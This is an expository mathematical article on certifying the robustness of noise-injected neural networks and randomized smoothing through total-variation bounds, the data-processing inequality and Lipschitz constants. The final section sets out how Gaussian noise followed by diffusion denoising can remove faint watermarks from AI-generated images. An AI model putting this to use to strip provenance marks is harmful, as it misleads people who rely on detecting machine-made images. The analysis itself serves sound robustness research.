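# Certifying the output stability of noise-injected neural networks with total-variation distance and the data-processing inequality

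## Noise-injected networks, output distributions and total-variation distance

A noise-injected neural network, or randomised network, adds fresh random noise to the input or to the values in a hidden layer each time it runs. The same photograph can therefore come out as "cat" on one run and "dog" on the next, so the network has a distribution over outputs for each input instead of a single output. Certifying the network's output stability means proving that no small change to the input can move this distribution by more than a stated amount, measured in total-variation distance. The proof is short because no processing after the noise can increase the distance between two distributions, a fact called the data-processing inequality.

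### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

People want such proofs because of adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) repeats a standard example, in which a small sticker on a stop sign makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign.

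The usual measure of a perturbation's size is an $\ell_p$ norm. If $\tau$ is the list of changes, one entry per pixel value, then

$$\|\tau\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\tau_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} \quad (1 \le p < \infty), \qquad \|\tau\|_\infty = \max_i |\tau_i| .$$

The choice of $p$ matters because a guarantee against $\ell_2$ changes of a given size differs from a guarantee against $\ell_\infty$ changes of the same size. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 0.01 gives a perturbation with $\ell_\infty$ norm 0.01 and $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.55. Changing a single number by 0.55 gives the same $\ell_2$ norm, but an $\ell_\infty$ norm 55 times larger. Neither norm models human sight. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, use a small norm as a workable stand-in for a change that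 a person would not notice, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the norm ball a threat model and not a complete theory of perceptual similarity.

Defences against these perturbations have two kinds of support. The first is empirical, meaning that the defence has survived the attacks people have tried on it. Surviving past attacks has been a poor guide to surviving new ones, and Lecuyer and colleagues give two examples. A new attack broke defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network, soon after its introduction. There was also hope that camera movement would spoil adversarial images in the real world, but some attacks withstand rotation and scaling. The empirical record is unreliable because an attack is a search, and as Zhao points out, a failed search may only mean that the attack was weak.

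A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance, called the certified radius, changes the prediction. The certified radius is a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. This bound is often loose, so a small certified radius does not show that a network is fragile.

### Networks that return distributions

A noise-injected network maps each input $x$ to a probability distribution $m(x)$ over labels, where $m(x)_k$ is the probability of label $k$. Getting a single label requires sampling from $m(x)$. An ordinary network is the special case where $m(x)$ puts all its probability on one label. Most of the networks considered here apply layers $g$, inject noise, and then apply layers $h$. If the noise is additive, $m(x)$ is the distribution of $h(g(x) + \text{noise})$. When the noise is added directly to the input, $g$ is the identity.

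There are two ways to use such a network. One is to run it once per query and take whatever label comes out. The other is to run it many times on the same input and return the most frequent label. With unlimited runs, this majority vote gives the smoothed classifier, the deterministic classifier

$$\hat f(x) = \arg\max_k \, m(x)_k ,$$

and randomised smoothing is the practice of building it and certifying a radius from its class probabilities.

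A single draw and a vote over many draws can behave very differently on the same image. If the correct label has probability 0.70, a single draw is wrong 30% of the time, while the vote is almost never wrong. But the vote is almost always wrong when the correct label has probability 0.35 and some wrong label has 0.40, even though a single draw is still right 35% of the time.

### Total-variation distance in three forms

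The total-variation (TV) distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any one event. It has two other forms, and all three are useful in proofs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \;=\; \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| \;=\; \tfrac12 \sum_k |P(k) - Q(k)| \;=\; \min_{(Y,Y')} \Pr[Y \neq Y'] .$$

The middle form is half the $L_1$ distance between the probabilities. For continuous distributions, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. The last form is a minimum over couplings, which are ways of drawing $Y$ and $Y'$ jointly so that $Y$ has distribution $P$ and $Y'$ has distribution $Q$.

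Take a network with three labels, an image $x$ and a perturbed copy $x+\tau$:

| | cat | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m(x)$ | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| $m(x+\tau)$ | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| smaller of the two | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The event with the largest difference is "cat", at 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. Its complement, "dog or fox", has the same difference with the sign reversed. Half the $L_1$ distance is also (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.15. The coupling makes the two draws agree as often as possible: both are "cat" with probability 0.55, both "dog" with 0.20, and both "fox" with 0.10. With the remaining probability of 0.15, the first draw is "cat" and the second is "dog" (0.05) or "fox" (0.10). Each draw then has the correct distribution for its image, and the two disagree with probability 0.15.

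The event, $L_1$ and coupling definitions of total-variation distance always give the same value. The event with the largest probability gap consists of the labels to which $P$ gives more probability than $Q$. Since both distributions sum to one, the excess on those labels equals the shortfall on the rest, so the gap is half the $L_1$ distance. No coupling can agree on label $k$ with probability greater than the smaller of $P(k)$ and $Q(k)$, so the total probability of agreement is at most 0.85, the sum of the table's bottom row. Valiant and Wootters (2025) give the full proof in *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling*, with a fair and a biased coin as their example.

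The 15% in the coupling form is not the rate at which two actual runs of the network disagree, because separate runs use independent noise. Two independent runs on the unchanged image $x$ already disagree with probability 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46, although the TV distance between $m(x)$ and itself is zero. A small TV distance means that the perturbation barely changes the output probabilities, but individual answers may still vary as much from run to run as before.

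### The data-processing inequality

The output distribution of a deep network is hard to write down, and so is the TV distance between two of them. At the noisy layer matters are much simpler, because the designer chose the noise and knows its distribution. The data-processing inequality carries a bound from the noisy layer to the output: if $P$ and $Q$ are two distributions and $h$ is any function or random procedure applied to both, then

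$$\mathrm{TV}(h(P), h(Q)) \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q),$$

where $h(P)$ stands for the distribution of the result when the value entering $h$ has distribution $P$.

For a deterministic $h$ the event form gives the proof. Let $B$ be any set of outputs and $h^{-1}(B)$ the set of values that $h$ sends into $B$. The result lands in $B$ exactly when the value entering $h$ lies in $h^{-1}(B)$, so

$$|h(P)(B) - h(Q)(B)| = |P(h^{-1}(B)) - Q(h^{-1}(B))| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

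because $h^{-1}(B)$ is one of the events that the definition of TV distance already considers. This holds for every $B$, hence for the worst one.

When $h$ is random, the coupling form gives a quicker proof. We draw $Z$ from $P$ and $Z'$ from $Q$ jointly so that they differ with probability exactly $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. If $Z = Z'$, we run the random procedure once and use the result for both. Otherwise, we run it separately on each. Each result has the right distribution, and the two can differ only when $Z$ and $Z'$ differ, so they disagree with probability at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. The TV distance between the output distributions is the smallest disagreement probability over all couplings, so it is also at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. Pinot and colleagues state the deterministic version in their 2021 paper. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026)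 states the version for random steps, and for a family of divergences besides TV.

The three-label example illustrates the data-processing inequality. Merging "cat" and "dog" into "pet" changes the distributions to (0.90, 0.10) and (0.80, 0.20) and reduces the distance between them from 0.15 to 0.10. Merging "dog" and "fox" instead leaves the distance at 0.15. A random step that replaces the original label with "cat" half the time reduces the distance to 0.075. This step halves the distance between any two distributions, so its contraction coefficient is one half. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) defines this coefficient as the largest possible ratio of the distance after a random step to the distance before it.

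Both proofs require that $h$ receive the input only through the noisy values. They assume nothing else about $h$, which can have any depth and any weights, and can include any software that acts on the label afterwards. Lecuyer and colleagues state this requirement explicitly for their own design, in which no skip connection may run from before the noise to after it. If later layers also receive the clean input, the bound no longer applies.

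### Lipschitz constants and TV-robustness

What remains is to relate a change in the input to a change at the noisy layer. A map $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x' .$$

The norms on the two sides may differ. For a linear layer with $\ell_2$ norms on both sides, the smallest valid $L$ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. For layers in sequence, the product of their constants is a valid constant for the whole sequence. Finding the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard, as Araujo (2021) notes in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, so in practice people compute upper bounds. A proof that uses too large an $L$ is still correct but gives a weaker guarantee.

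A noise-injected network is $(r, \varepsilon)$-TV-robust if, for every input $x$ and every change $\tau$,

$$\|\tau\| \le r \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{TV}\big(m(x),\, m(x+\tau)\big) \le \varepsilon .$$

This definition comes from Pinot and colleagues (2021), with $r$ in place of their symbol for the attack size. An input change of norm at most $r$ shifts the values entering the noisy layer by at most $Lr$. Adding noise turns the original and shifted values into two distributions, which overlap heavily if the noise is wide compared with $Lr$. For Gaussian noise of fixed scale $\sigma$, an explicit formula in $Lr/\sigma$ gives $\varepsilon$. By the data-processing inequality, the same $\varepsilon$ bounds the total-variation distance between the output distributions. This argument requires a bound on how much the layers before the noise stretch distances, whereas a certificate for a deterministic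 network based on Lipschitz constants, such as the margin bound in Zhao, requires one for the entire network.

Without noise, the definition is close to useless because only a constant classifier can satisfy it for $\varepsilon$ below 1. The TV distance between two fixed labels is either 0 or 1, so a deterministic classifier would have to keep its label under every change of size $r$, starting from every input. Steps of size $r$ can connect any two inputs, so the label would have to be the same everywhere. Noise lets the label probabilities change gradually between inputs.

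TV-robustness gives different guarantees for the two uses of the network. For a single draw, "the label is wrong" is an event, so any permitted change to the input raises its probability by at most $\varepsilon$. Pinot and colleagues average this over the data and conclude that the error rate under attack exceeds the ordinary error rate by at most $\varepsilon$. Relying on this bound doesn't require examining individual images or running the network repeatedly. But the bound covers only one draw at a time. If the network errs 30% of the time on an unaltered image, submitting that image five times produces at least one wrong answer with probability 83%, so an attacker who needs only one success may not have to perturb the image.

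For the majority class, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels at $x$. A permitted change can lower the first by $\varepsilon$ and raise any other by $\varepsilon$, so the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change if

$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the required gap is 0.30. The image in the table has a gap of 0.50, so "cat" is certified at radius $r$. An image with probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 has a gap of only 0.10 and is not certified, though a single draw on it still returns the first label with probability at least 0.30 after any permitted change. The majority certificate is stronger because it guarantees a fixed answer, but it has to be checked for each image and requires $p_1$ and $p_2$. No formula gives these probabilities for a deep network, so one has to estimate them from repeated runs, as Lecuyer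 and colleagues do for the average class scores in their method. The certificate then holds with a chosen level of confidence.

### Where the theory came from

Noise was used as a defence before anyone had a theory of it. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) traces explicit randomisation at inference time to a 2017 competition entry that applied random geometric transformations to each image. Others then switched off activations at random or added Gaussian noise to selected layers. These defences did well in experiments, but their designers did not formally explain why the noise should help or how much it could reduce accuracy.

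In 2018, Lecuyer and colleagues gave a first account of output stability in noise-injected networks using differential privacy, a framework for adding noise to database queries so that no single record has much effect on the answer. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. The post-processing property of differential privacy is the counterpart of the data-processing inequality, and when the multiplicative factor in the privacy condition is one, the condition is exactly a bound on TV distance. Later work on randomised smoothing sharpened the certificates for the majority class.

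In 2019, Pinot and colleagues instead studied the noisy network itself. They considered noise from the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian, and bounded TV distance indirectly through the Rényi divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions that is easier to compute for such noise. Their definition of robustness also allowed a set fraction of inputs to violate the bound. In 2021, Pinot and colleagues removed that allowance, computed the TV distance for Gaussian noise directly, and showed that the $2\varepsilon$ condition also applies to smoothed classifiers.

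### What each kind of evidence can show

A proven guarantee covers every perturbation within the norm bound, including those from attacks not yet invented. It depends on its assumptions about the noise, the Lipschitz bound and the absence of skip connections being correct. It also does not show that the network is useful, since a network that ignores its input and guesses at random is $(r, 0)$-TV-robust for every $r$.

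*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) proves that when a shift of the input moves the noise distribution too far in TV distance, some base classifier has a smoothed version that is not robust to that shift. This impossibility result rules out a guarantee that would hold for all base classifiers, but it does not show that a particular trained network fails.

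A computed certificate applies to a particular network. The share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and that are certified against attacks of a given size is a lower bound on its accuracy under any attack of that size, up to the statistical error in estimating the probabilities. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the bound on $L$ may be loose.

Testing a network with attacks gives an upper bound on its robustness, because each successful attack shows that a harmful perturbation exists. For noisy networks, this bound can be misleadingly high if the attacker follows the gradient from one random draw of the noise, since the gradient may point in a different direction on the next draw. Pinot and colleagues therefore tested their 2019 networks with Expectation Over Transformation, an attack that averages over the noise before choosing the perturbation.

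## Proof for additive Gaussian noise

Suppose the noise between the layers $g$ and $h$ is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an independent draw for every feature that $g$ computes. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, with the $\ell_2$ norm on the feature side, then the network is $(r,\varepsilon)$-TV-robust with

$$\varepsilon = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{Lr}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$.

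### Two Gaussians with the same covariance

Add noise from $N(0,\sigma^2 I)$ to two points $a$ and $b$, and call the resulting densities $p_a$ and $p_b$. The event with the largest probability gap is the set of values where $p_a$ exceeds $p_b$. The logarithm of the density ratio is

$$\log\frac{p_a(z)}{p_b(z)} = \frac{\|z-b\|^2-\|z-a\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is positive exactly when $z$ is closer to $a$ than to $b$. The event is therefore a half-space, and its edge is the flat boundary midway between the two points.

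A noisy copy of $a$ leaves this half-space only if the noise carries it more than half the distance towards $b$. Only the component of the noise along the line from $a$ to $b$ matters for this, and that component is a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ in any number of dimensions. So the noisy copy of $a$ stays on its own side with probability $\Phi(\|a-b\|/2\sigma)$, while a noisy copy of $b$ crosses to $a$'s side with probability $1-\Phi(\|a-b\|/2\sigma)$. Subtracting gives

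$$\mathrm{TV}\big(N(a,\sigma^2 I),\,N(b,\sigma^2 I)\big) = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|a-b\|}{2\sigma}\right)-1 .$$

The noise may also have a general covariance matrix $\Sigma$, as long as $\Sigma$ is invertible. Multiplying every value by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ turns the noise into standard noise. This step leaves the TV distance unchanged, because the data-processing inequality applies both to the multiplication and to its inverse. The result is

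$$\mathrm{TV}\big(N(a,\Sigma),N(b,\Sigma)\big) = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|a-b\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}}{2}\right)-1, \qquad \|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

Pinot and colleagues (2021) prove this formula by working with $\Sigma$ throughout. The weighted norm measures a shift relative to the noise in that direction. With variances of 1 and 4 along two axes, a shift of length 1 gives a TV distance of 0.38 along the first axis and 0.20 along the second. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget would choose the first axis. Splitting the same total variance evenly, at 2.5 per axis, gives a distance of 0.25 in every direction, so isotropic noise is the natural choice against $\ell_2$ perturbations.

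The proof requires both Gaussians to have the same covariance. If the covariance depends on the input, as it does with multiplicative noise, the region where one density exceeds the other is generally not a half-space.

The distance depends only on the ratio of the shift to the noise:

| Shift divided by $\sigma$ | TV distance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.38 |
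| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.95 |

For small shifts, the TV distance is close to $\|a-b\|/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.4\,\|a-b\|/\sigma$. It never exceeds this linear approximation, and it grows more slowly as the shift increases.

Bounding the TV distance through another divergence gives a looser bound. The Rényi divergence of order $\beta$ between the two Gaussians is $\beta\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2$, and general inequalities convert it into a bound on TV distance. When $\|a-b\|/\sigma$ is 0.5 and 1, the conversion that Pinot and colleagues use gives bounds of at best 0.25 and 0.49, while the exact distances are 0.20 and 0.38.

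The standard privacy formula loses more. Lecuyer and colleagues take from it a noise level that ensures

$$P(A)\le e^{\eta}Q(A)+\delta$$

for every event $A$, with $\eta \le 1$. Applying this inequality to an event and to its complement, with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged, gives a TV distance of at most $(e^{\eta}-1+2\delta)/(e^{\eta}+1)$. At a ratio of 0.5, the best choice of $\eta$ and $\delta$ that the formula allows yields only 0.55. The term $\delta$ cannot be zero because the density ratio of two shifted Gaussians is unbounded far from their centres. For this reason, as *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) points out, Gaussian noise satisfies no privacy guarantee with $\delta = 0$ and a finite $\eta$. TV distance avoids the difficulty, since the regions where the ratio is extreme have very little probability.

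### From the noisy layer to the output

Let $\tau$ be an input change of norm at most $r$. The noisy features have distribution $N(g(x),\sigma^2 I)$ before the change and $N(g(x+\tau),\sigma^2 I)$ after it. The later layers $h$ receive nothing but the noisy features, so the data-processing inequality and the Gaussian formula give

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(m(x),m(x+\tau)\big)\;\le\; 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|g(x+\tau)-g(x)\|}{2\sigma}\right)-1 .$$

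The Lipschitz condition bounds the distance in the numerator by $Lr$. Since $\Phi$ is increasing, replacing that distance with $Lr$ cannot lower the right-hand side, which completes the proof.

For example, let $L=2$ and $\sigma=1$. An input change of norm 0.25 moves the features by at most 0.5, and $\varepsilon = 2\Phi(0.25)-1 \approx 0.20$. A change of norm 0.5 moves them by at most 1, and $\varepsilon = 2\Phi(0.5)-1\approx 0.38$. One can also solve for the noise that a target requires:

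$$\sigma = \frac{Lr}{2\,\Phi^{-1}\!\big((1+\varepsilon)/2\big)} .$$

Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.10 at $r=0.5$ requires $\sigma\approx 4$, so reducing it nearly fourfold takes four times as much noise.

Pinot and colleagues published the two parts of this result separately. Their 2021 theorem bounds the TV distance for noise added to the input, where $L=1$. In 2019, they bounded the Rényi divergence for noise added after layer $i$ of a network. Instead of $Lr$, they used the sensitivity of the first $i$ layers, which is the largest distance between $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ over all pairs of inputs at most $r$ apart. Sensitivity is never larger than $Lr$ and can be much smaller. For instance, if a layer's outputs all lie between 0 and 1, no feature can change by more than 1, however large $r$ is.

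Theorem 7 of the 2021 paper contains a misprint. Its statement gives the Rényi divergence as $r^2\beta/2\sigma$, while the proof correctly derives $r^2\beta/2\sigma^2$. The two agree only at $\sigma=1$. At $\sigma=0.25$, the printed expression is a quarter of the correct value and would overstate the network's robustness. The TV part of the theorem is correct.

### Why later layers cost nothing

A large weight in $h$ can greatly amplify a small difference between two feature vectors, but $\varepsilon$ stays the same because $h$ amplifies the noise along with the difference.

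Statistical testing gives another way to see this. Suppose an observer sees one output and has to decide whether the input was $x$ or $x+\tau$. The observer can err by reporting a change when there was none, or by missing a real one. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, use the fact that the probabilities of these two errors always add up to at least one minus the TV distance. With $\varepsilon=0.20$ they add up to at least 0.80, so if the two inputs are equally likely, the observer is right at most 60% of the time. Any choice of later layers, followed by any reading of the label, is one way of performing this test on the noisy features, so adding layers cannot make the observer more accurate than the best test.

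A designer can therefore add a noisy front end to an existing network, as Lecuyer and colleagues did for Inception-v3, a large pre-trained image classifier. They trained a small auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and added noise after its first convolution. They then placed it in front of Inception and trained the combination for another 20,000 steps. To establish the guarantee, they only had to analyze that first convolution, not Inception itself.

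### The bound is exact for arbitrary later layers

No smaller $\varepsilon$ is valid for every $h$. Take two inputs at distance $r$ whose features are exactly $Lr$ apart, and let $h$ output which of the two feature vectors is nearer to the noisy value. This $h$ is a half-space classifier whose decision region attains the TV distance between the two Gaussians, so the TV distance between its output distributions is exactly $2\Phi(Lr/2\sigma)-1$.

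In one dimension, let $g(x)=2x$ and $\sigma=1$. The inputs 0 and 0.5 then have features 0 and 1. If $h$ outputs "high" whenever the noisy feature exceeds 0.5, the probability of "high" is 0.31 for the first input and 0.69 for the second. The difference, 0.38, equals the total-variation distance between the two noisy features.

If the threshold moves to 3, the probability of "high" is 0.001 at the first input and 0.023 at the second. The difference is about 0.02, but the bound is still 0.38. A half-space classifier attains the bound only for pairs of inputs on opposite sides of its boundary and equally far from it. Real networks also fall short of the bound because their boundaries curve, the worst direction for $g$ may not affect the output of $h$, and the available value of $L$ is usually an overestimate.

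Some of this slack disappears once the probability of an event at the original input is known. If an event has probability $p$ at $x$, its probability at $x+\tau$ is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{Lr}{\sigma}\right).$$

For noise added to the input, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states this bound and a matching lower bound, both of which hold for any architecture. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) expresses the same fact as a Lipschitz condition. After applying $\Phi^{-1}$, each class probability is a function of the input with Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$, even if the base classifier is not smooth. With noise at a hidden layer, the constant becomes $L/\sigma$.

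At $Lr/\sigma=0.5$, the bound allows a probability of 0.40 to rise to 0.60, which is the full 0.20 allowed by the TV bound. But 0.05 can rise only to 0.13, and 0.01 only to 0.03. The TV bound is the largest rise over all values of $p$, so it overstates the possible rise for events that are nearly impossible or nearly certain. Dong and colleagues base their definition of privacy on this whole curve instead of a single number. They cite a theorem of Blackwell showing that the curve contains at least as much information as any measure of difference that obeys the data-processing inequality, including TV distance.

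### Only the ratio of σ to L matters

Suppose every feature is multiplied by 10 and the later layers begin by dividing by 10. The network computes the same function as before when there is no noise, but if noise is added with the same $\sigma$, the division shrinks its effect to a tenth of what it was. The bound reflects this because $L$ grows tenfold. In the example with $L=2$, $\sigma=1$ and $r=0.25$, $L$ becomes 20 and $\varepsilon$ rises from 0.20 to 0.99. Multiplying $\sigma$ by 10 as well restores the original network and bound.

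The effect of the noise therefore depends on the ratio of the feature scale to $\sigma$. The same ratio matters for Gaussian noise in the privacy literature, where *Enhancing Differentially Private Mechanisms via Empirical Bayes* (2026) sets $\sigma$ to at least the sensitivity divided by the privacy parameter.

Ordinary training also tends to scale up the features, because larger features reduce the noise's relative effect and lower the training loss. Lecuyer and colleagues report that, left unchecked, training scales up the layers before the noise and voids the guarantee. They prevent this by holding the sensitivity constant. For $\ell_2$ perturbations, after each gradient step, they project the weights before the noise so that those layers return to a Lipschitz constant of 1. The later layers train as usual. They also found that networks trained without noise had almost no certified accuracy,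 even though this would stop the features from growing in response to the noise and the proof would still hold, since it concerns only the noise at prediction time.

### Where to put the noise

Adding noise to the input requires no analysis of the network, because the identity map has $L=1$. The guarantee then holds for any classifier, including one whose weights are secret. Tian and Tandon (2024), in *Inference Privacy*, compare this with the opposite extreme, noise on the final output, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. They wanted to hide users' inputs rather than resist attacks, but the mathematics is the same, and the noise they need is proportional to $L$. They could not make output noise work for an ordinary ResNet-18 image classifier because its constant was too large. On networks built to have a constant of 1, output noise worked and preserved more accuracy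 than input noise with the same guarantee.

Moving the noise deeper makes $L$ harder to bound. The usual method multiplies the layers' constants, and the product can be far too large. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, giving a product of 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With $\sigma=1$ and $r=0.5$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.20 using the true constant and 0.68 using the product.

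Some common layers have no useful constant. Lecuyer and colleagues had to remove a step that standardised each image because the step's sensitivity depended on the image, and they found that batch normalisation posed a similar problem. They recommend placing the noise early in the network.

Despite this difficulty, adding noise deeper in the network can reduce accuracy less, though in principle a linear $g$ offers no such advantage. Suppose $g$ multiplies the input by a matrix $W$ with largest singular value $L$. Input noise of scale $\sigma$ then produces feature noise with covariance $\sigma^2WW^{\top}$. To give the same $\varepsilon$, noise added after the layer needs scale $L\sigma$. Its covariance is $L^2\sigma^2I$, which is at least as wide in every direction. A network with input noise could reproduce this distribution by adding Gaussian noise with the remaining covariance after the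 layer. Any accuracy achievable with noise after a linear layer is therefore also achievable with noise on the input, although one network may be easier to find by training.

A non-linear $g$ can do much better. Consider distinguishing the origin from points at distance $6\sigma$ in random directions in 3,072 dimensions. The map $g(x)=\|x\|$ has $L=1$ and outputs a single feature. With noise of scale $\sigma$ on that feature, a threshold at $3\sigma$ errs 0.1% of the time. With noise of scale $\sigma$ on the input, the squared length of the noisy vector averages $3{,}072\sigma^2$ for the origin and $3{,}108\sigma^2$ for the distant points, each with a standard deviation of about $79\sigma^2$, so even the best classifier errs about 41% of the time. Both designs have the same $\varepsilon$ at every $r$, but noise on the feature does less harm because $g$ has already discarded the thousands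 of directions that are irrelevant to the task.

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *SPLITZ*, put the noise between these extremes. They measured the Lipschitz constants of individual layers in three pre-trained image classifiers. The constants varied widely and were often larger in the second half of the network. This favours splitting the network early, so that the layers with large constants come after the noise, where they do not affect the bound. In their experiments on small colour images, splitting after the first layer was enough to outperform smoothing on the input.

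Part of that improvement comes from training, since their loss function also penalises the constant of the first part. They use a local constant, which limits how far $g$ can move the features of one particular $x$ when the input changes by at most $\gamma$. A local constant is often smaller than the global one, but it is valid only within its own radius. If $R$ is the certified radius of the later part, measured at the noisy layer, the certified radius at the input is

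$$\max_{\gamma\ge 0}\;\min\left\{\frac{R}{L^{(\gamma)}(x)},\;\gamma\right\}.$$

Suppose $R=0.6$ and the local constant is 1.0 within distance 0.5 of $x$. Dividing $R$ by the constant gives 0.6, but the constant is valid only up to distance 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5. If the constant is 1.1 within distance 0.55, the certified radius increases to $0.6/1.1 \approx 0.545$. Local constants can be used in the TV bound in the same way, but they give an $\varepsilon$ for one input, while $(r,\varepsilon)$-TV-robustness requires a single $\varepsilon$ for all inputs.

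Zhao describes the practical aim as making the layers before the noise less sensitive to small perturbations, so that less noise is needed and accuracy drops less. The layers must still separate the classes. Shrinking all the features equally does not help, because it leaves the ratio of noise to signal unchanged.

### Error rates under attack for single draws

For a network that answers each query with a single draw, the ordinary risk $R$ is the average probability of a wrong label, over images $x$ with correct labels $y$. The adversarial risk $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the same average when an attacker chooses the worst permitted change for each image:

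$$R=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Pr[\hat y(x)\ne y],\qquad R_{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sup_{\|\tau\|\le r}\Pr[\hat y(x+\tau)\ne y],$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is a draw from $m(x)$. In this notation, the single-draw bound from Pinot and colleagues' 2021 paper is

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}\le R+\varepsilon .$$

Every permitted change to an image raises its error probability by at most $\varepsilon$. This includes the worst change, so averaging over the images gives the theorem.

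In the definition of $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$, the attacker chooses $\tau$ before the network draws its noise. The attacker may know the weights, the noise level and the correct label, but not the noise. If the attacker can predict the noise, the network is effectively deterministic and the bound no longer applies.

For Gaussian noise, the bound that depends on $p$ leads to a better result. It applies to the error probability of each image, and it is a concave function of $p$, so by Jensen's inequality (the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average)

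$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}\le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(R)+\frac{Lr}{\sigma}\right).$$

Pinot and colleagues mention the possibility of such bounds in a remark and connect it to Dong and colleagues' work. For a network with $L=2$, $\sigma=1$ and an ordinary risk of 10%, the two bounds compare as follows:

| $r$ | $\varepsilon$ | $R+\varepsilon$ | Bound using the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
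| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The curve helps most when the network is accurate and the attack is small.

Neither bound guarantees a correct answer on any particular image. An image that the network mislabels 40% of the time may be mislabeled 60% of the time after a change of norm 0.25. The average also does not show how errors are distributed across images. With an ordinary risk of 10%, the network could mislabel every image 10% of the time, or it could mislabel a tenth of the images almost always, and $R+\varepsilon$ is the same in both cases.

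The bound also weakens when an attacker can observe several answers. If the network runs $n$ times on the same input with independent noise, the joint distribution of all the noisy features is again Gaussian, and the shift between its two possible centres is $\sqrt n$ times larger. The TV distance between the two collections of answers is therefore at most

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,Lr}{2\sigma}\right)-1 .$$

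At $Lr/\sigma=0.5$, this is 0.20 for one run, 0.79 for 25 runs and 0.99 for 100. Averaging over many runs removes the noise, which also removes the protection that TV distance provides for one draw.

The risk $R$ in these bounds is an average over the population of images, and a test set only estimates it. Pinot and colleagues also tried to bound $R$ from the error on the training set. Their bound depends on the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover the training images. In the worst case, that number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. They concede that the bound is then too large to be informative, so an estimate from held-out images is more useful.

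### From pairs of inputs to pairs of distributions

The Gaussian bound also extends from two inputs to two populations of inputs. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, use this extension to show that some watermarks on AI-generated images are removable. They measure the difference between watermarked and unmarked images by the Wasserstein distance $W$. This is the smallest average distance between paired images, over all ways of pairing one population with the other. If every image then receives Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$, the TV distance between the two noisy populations is at most

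$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sigma}\right)-1 .$$

The proof pairs images from the two populations so that the average distance within pairs, $W$, is as small as possible. The Gaussian formula gives the TV distance between the noisy versions of each pair, and the TV distance between the two noisy populations is at most the average of these values. Because the formula is concave in the distance between the images, Jensen's inequality bounds that average by the formula's value at $W$. If the noise is added after a map with Lipschitz constant $L$, then $LW$ replaces $W$. Saberi and colleagues similarly treat noise in a latent space, the internal representation of an image model, by measuring $W$ there.

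In their setting, the attacker adds noise to the image and then denoises it with a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise step by step. Denoising is post-processing, so it cannot increase the TV distance between the populations. Any detector's rates of missed watermarks and false alarms must therefore sum to at least one minus the TV bound. A diffusion model also shrinks the image by a factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ before adding noise of scale $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}$, and these two numbers enter the bound as $L$ and $\sigma$. The bound is useful only against faint watermarks. RivaGAN, which is faint, changes an image by an average $\ell_2$ distance of 4.19, compared with 117.58 for TreeRing. Noise strong enough to hide TreeRing's change would ruin the image, and the attack did not defeat TreeRing in their experiments.

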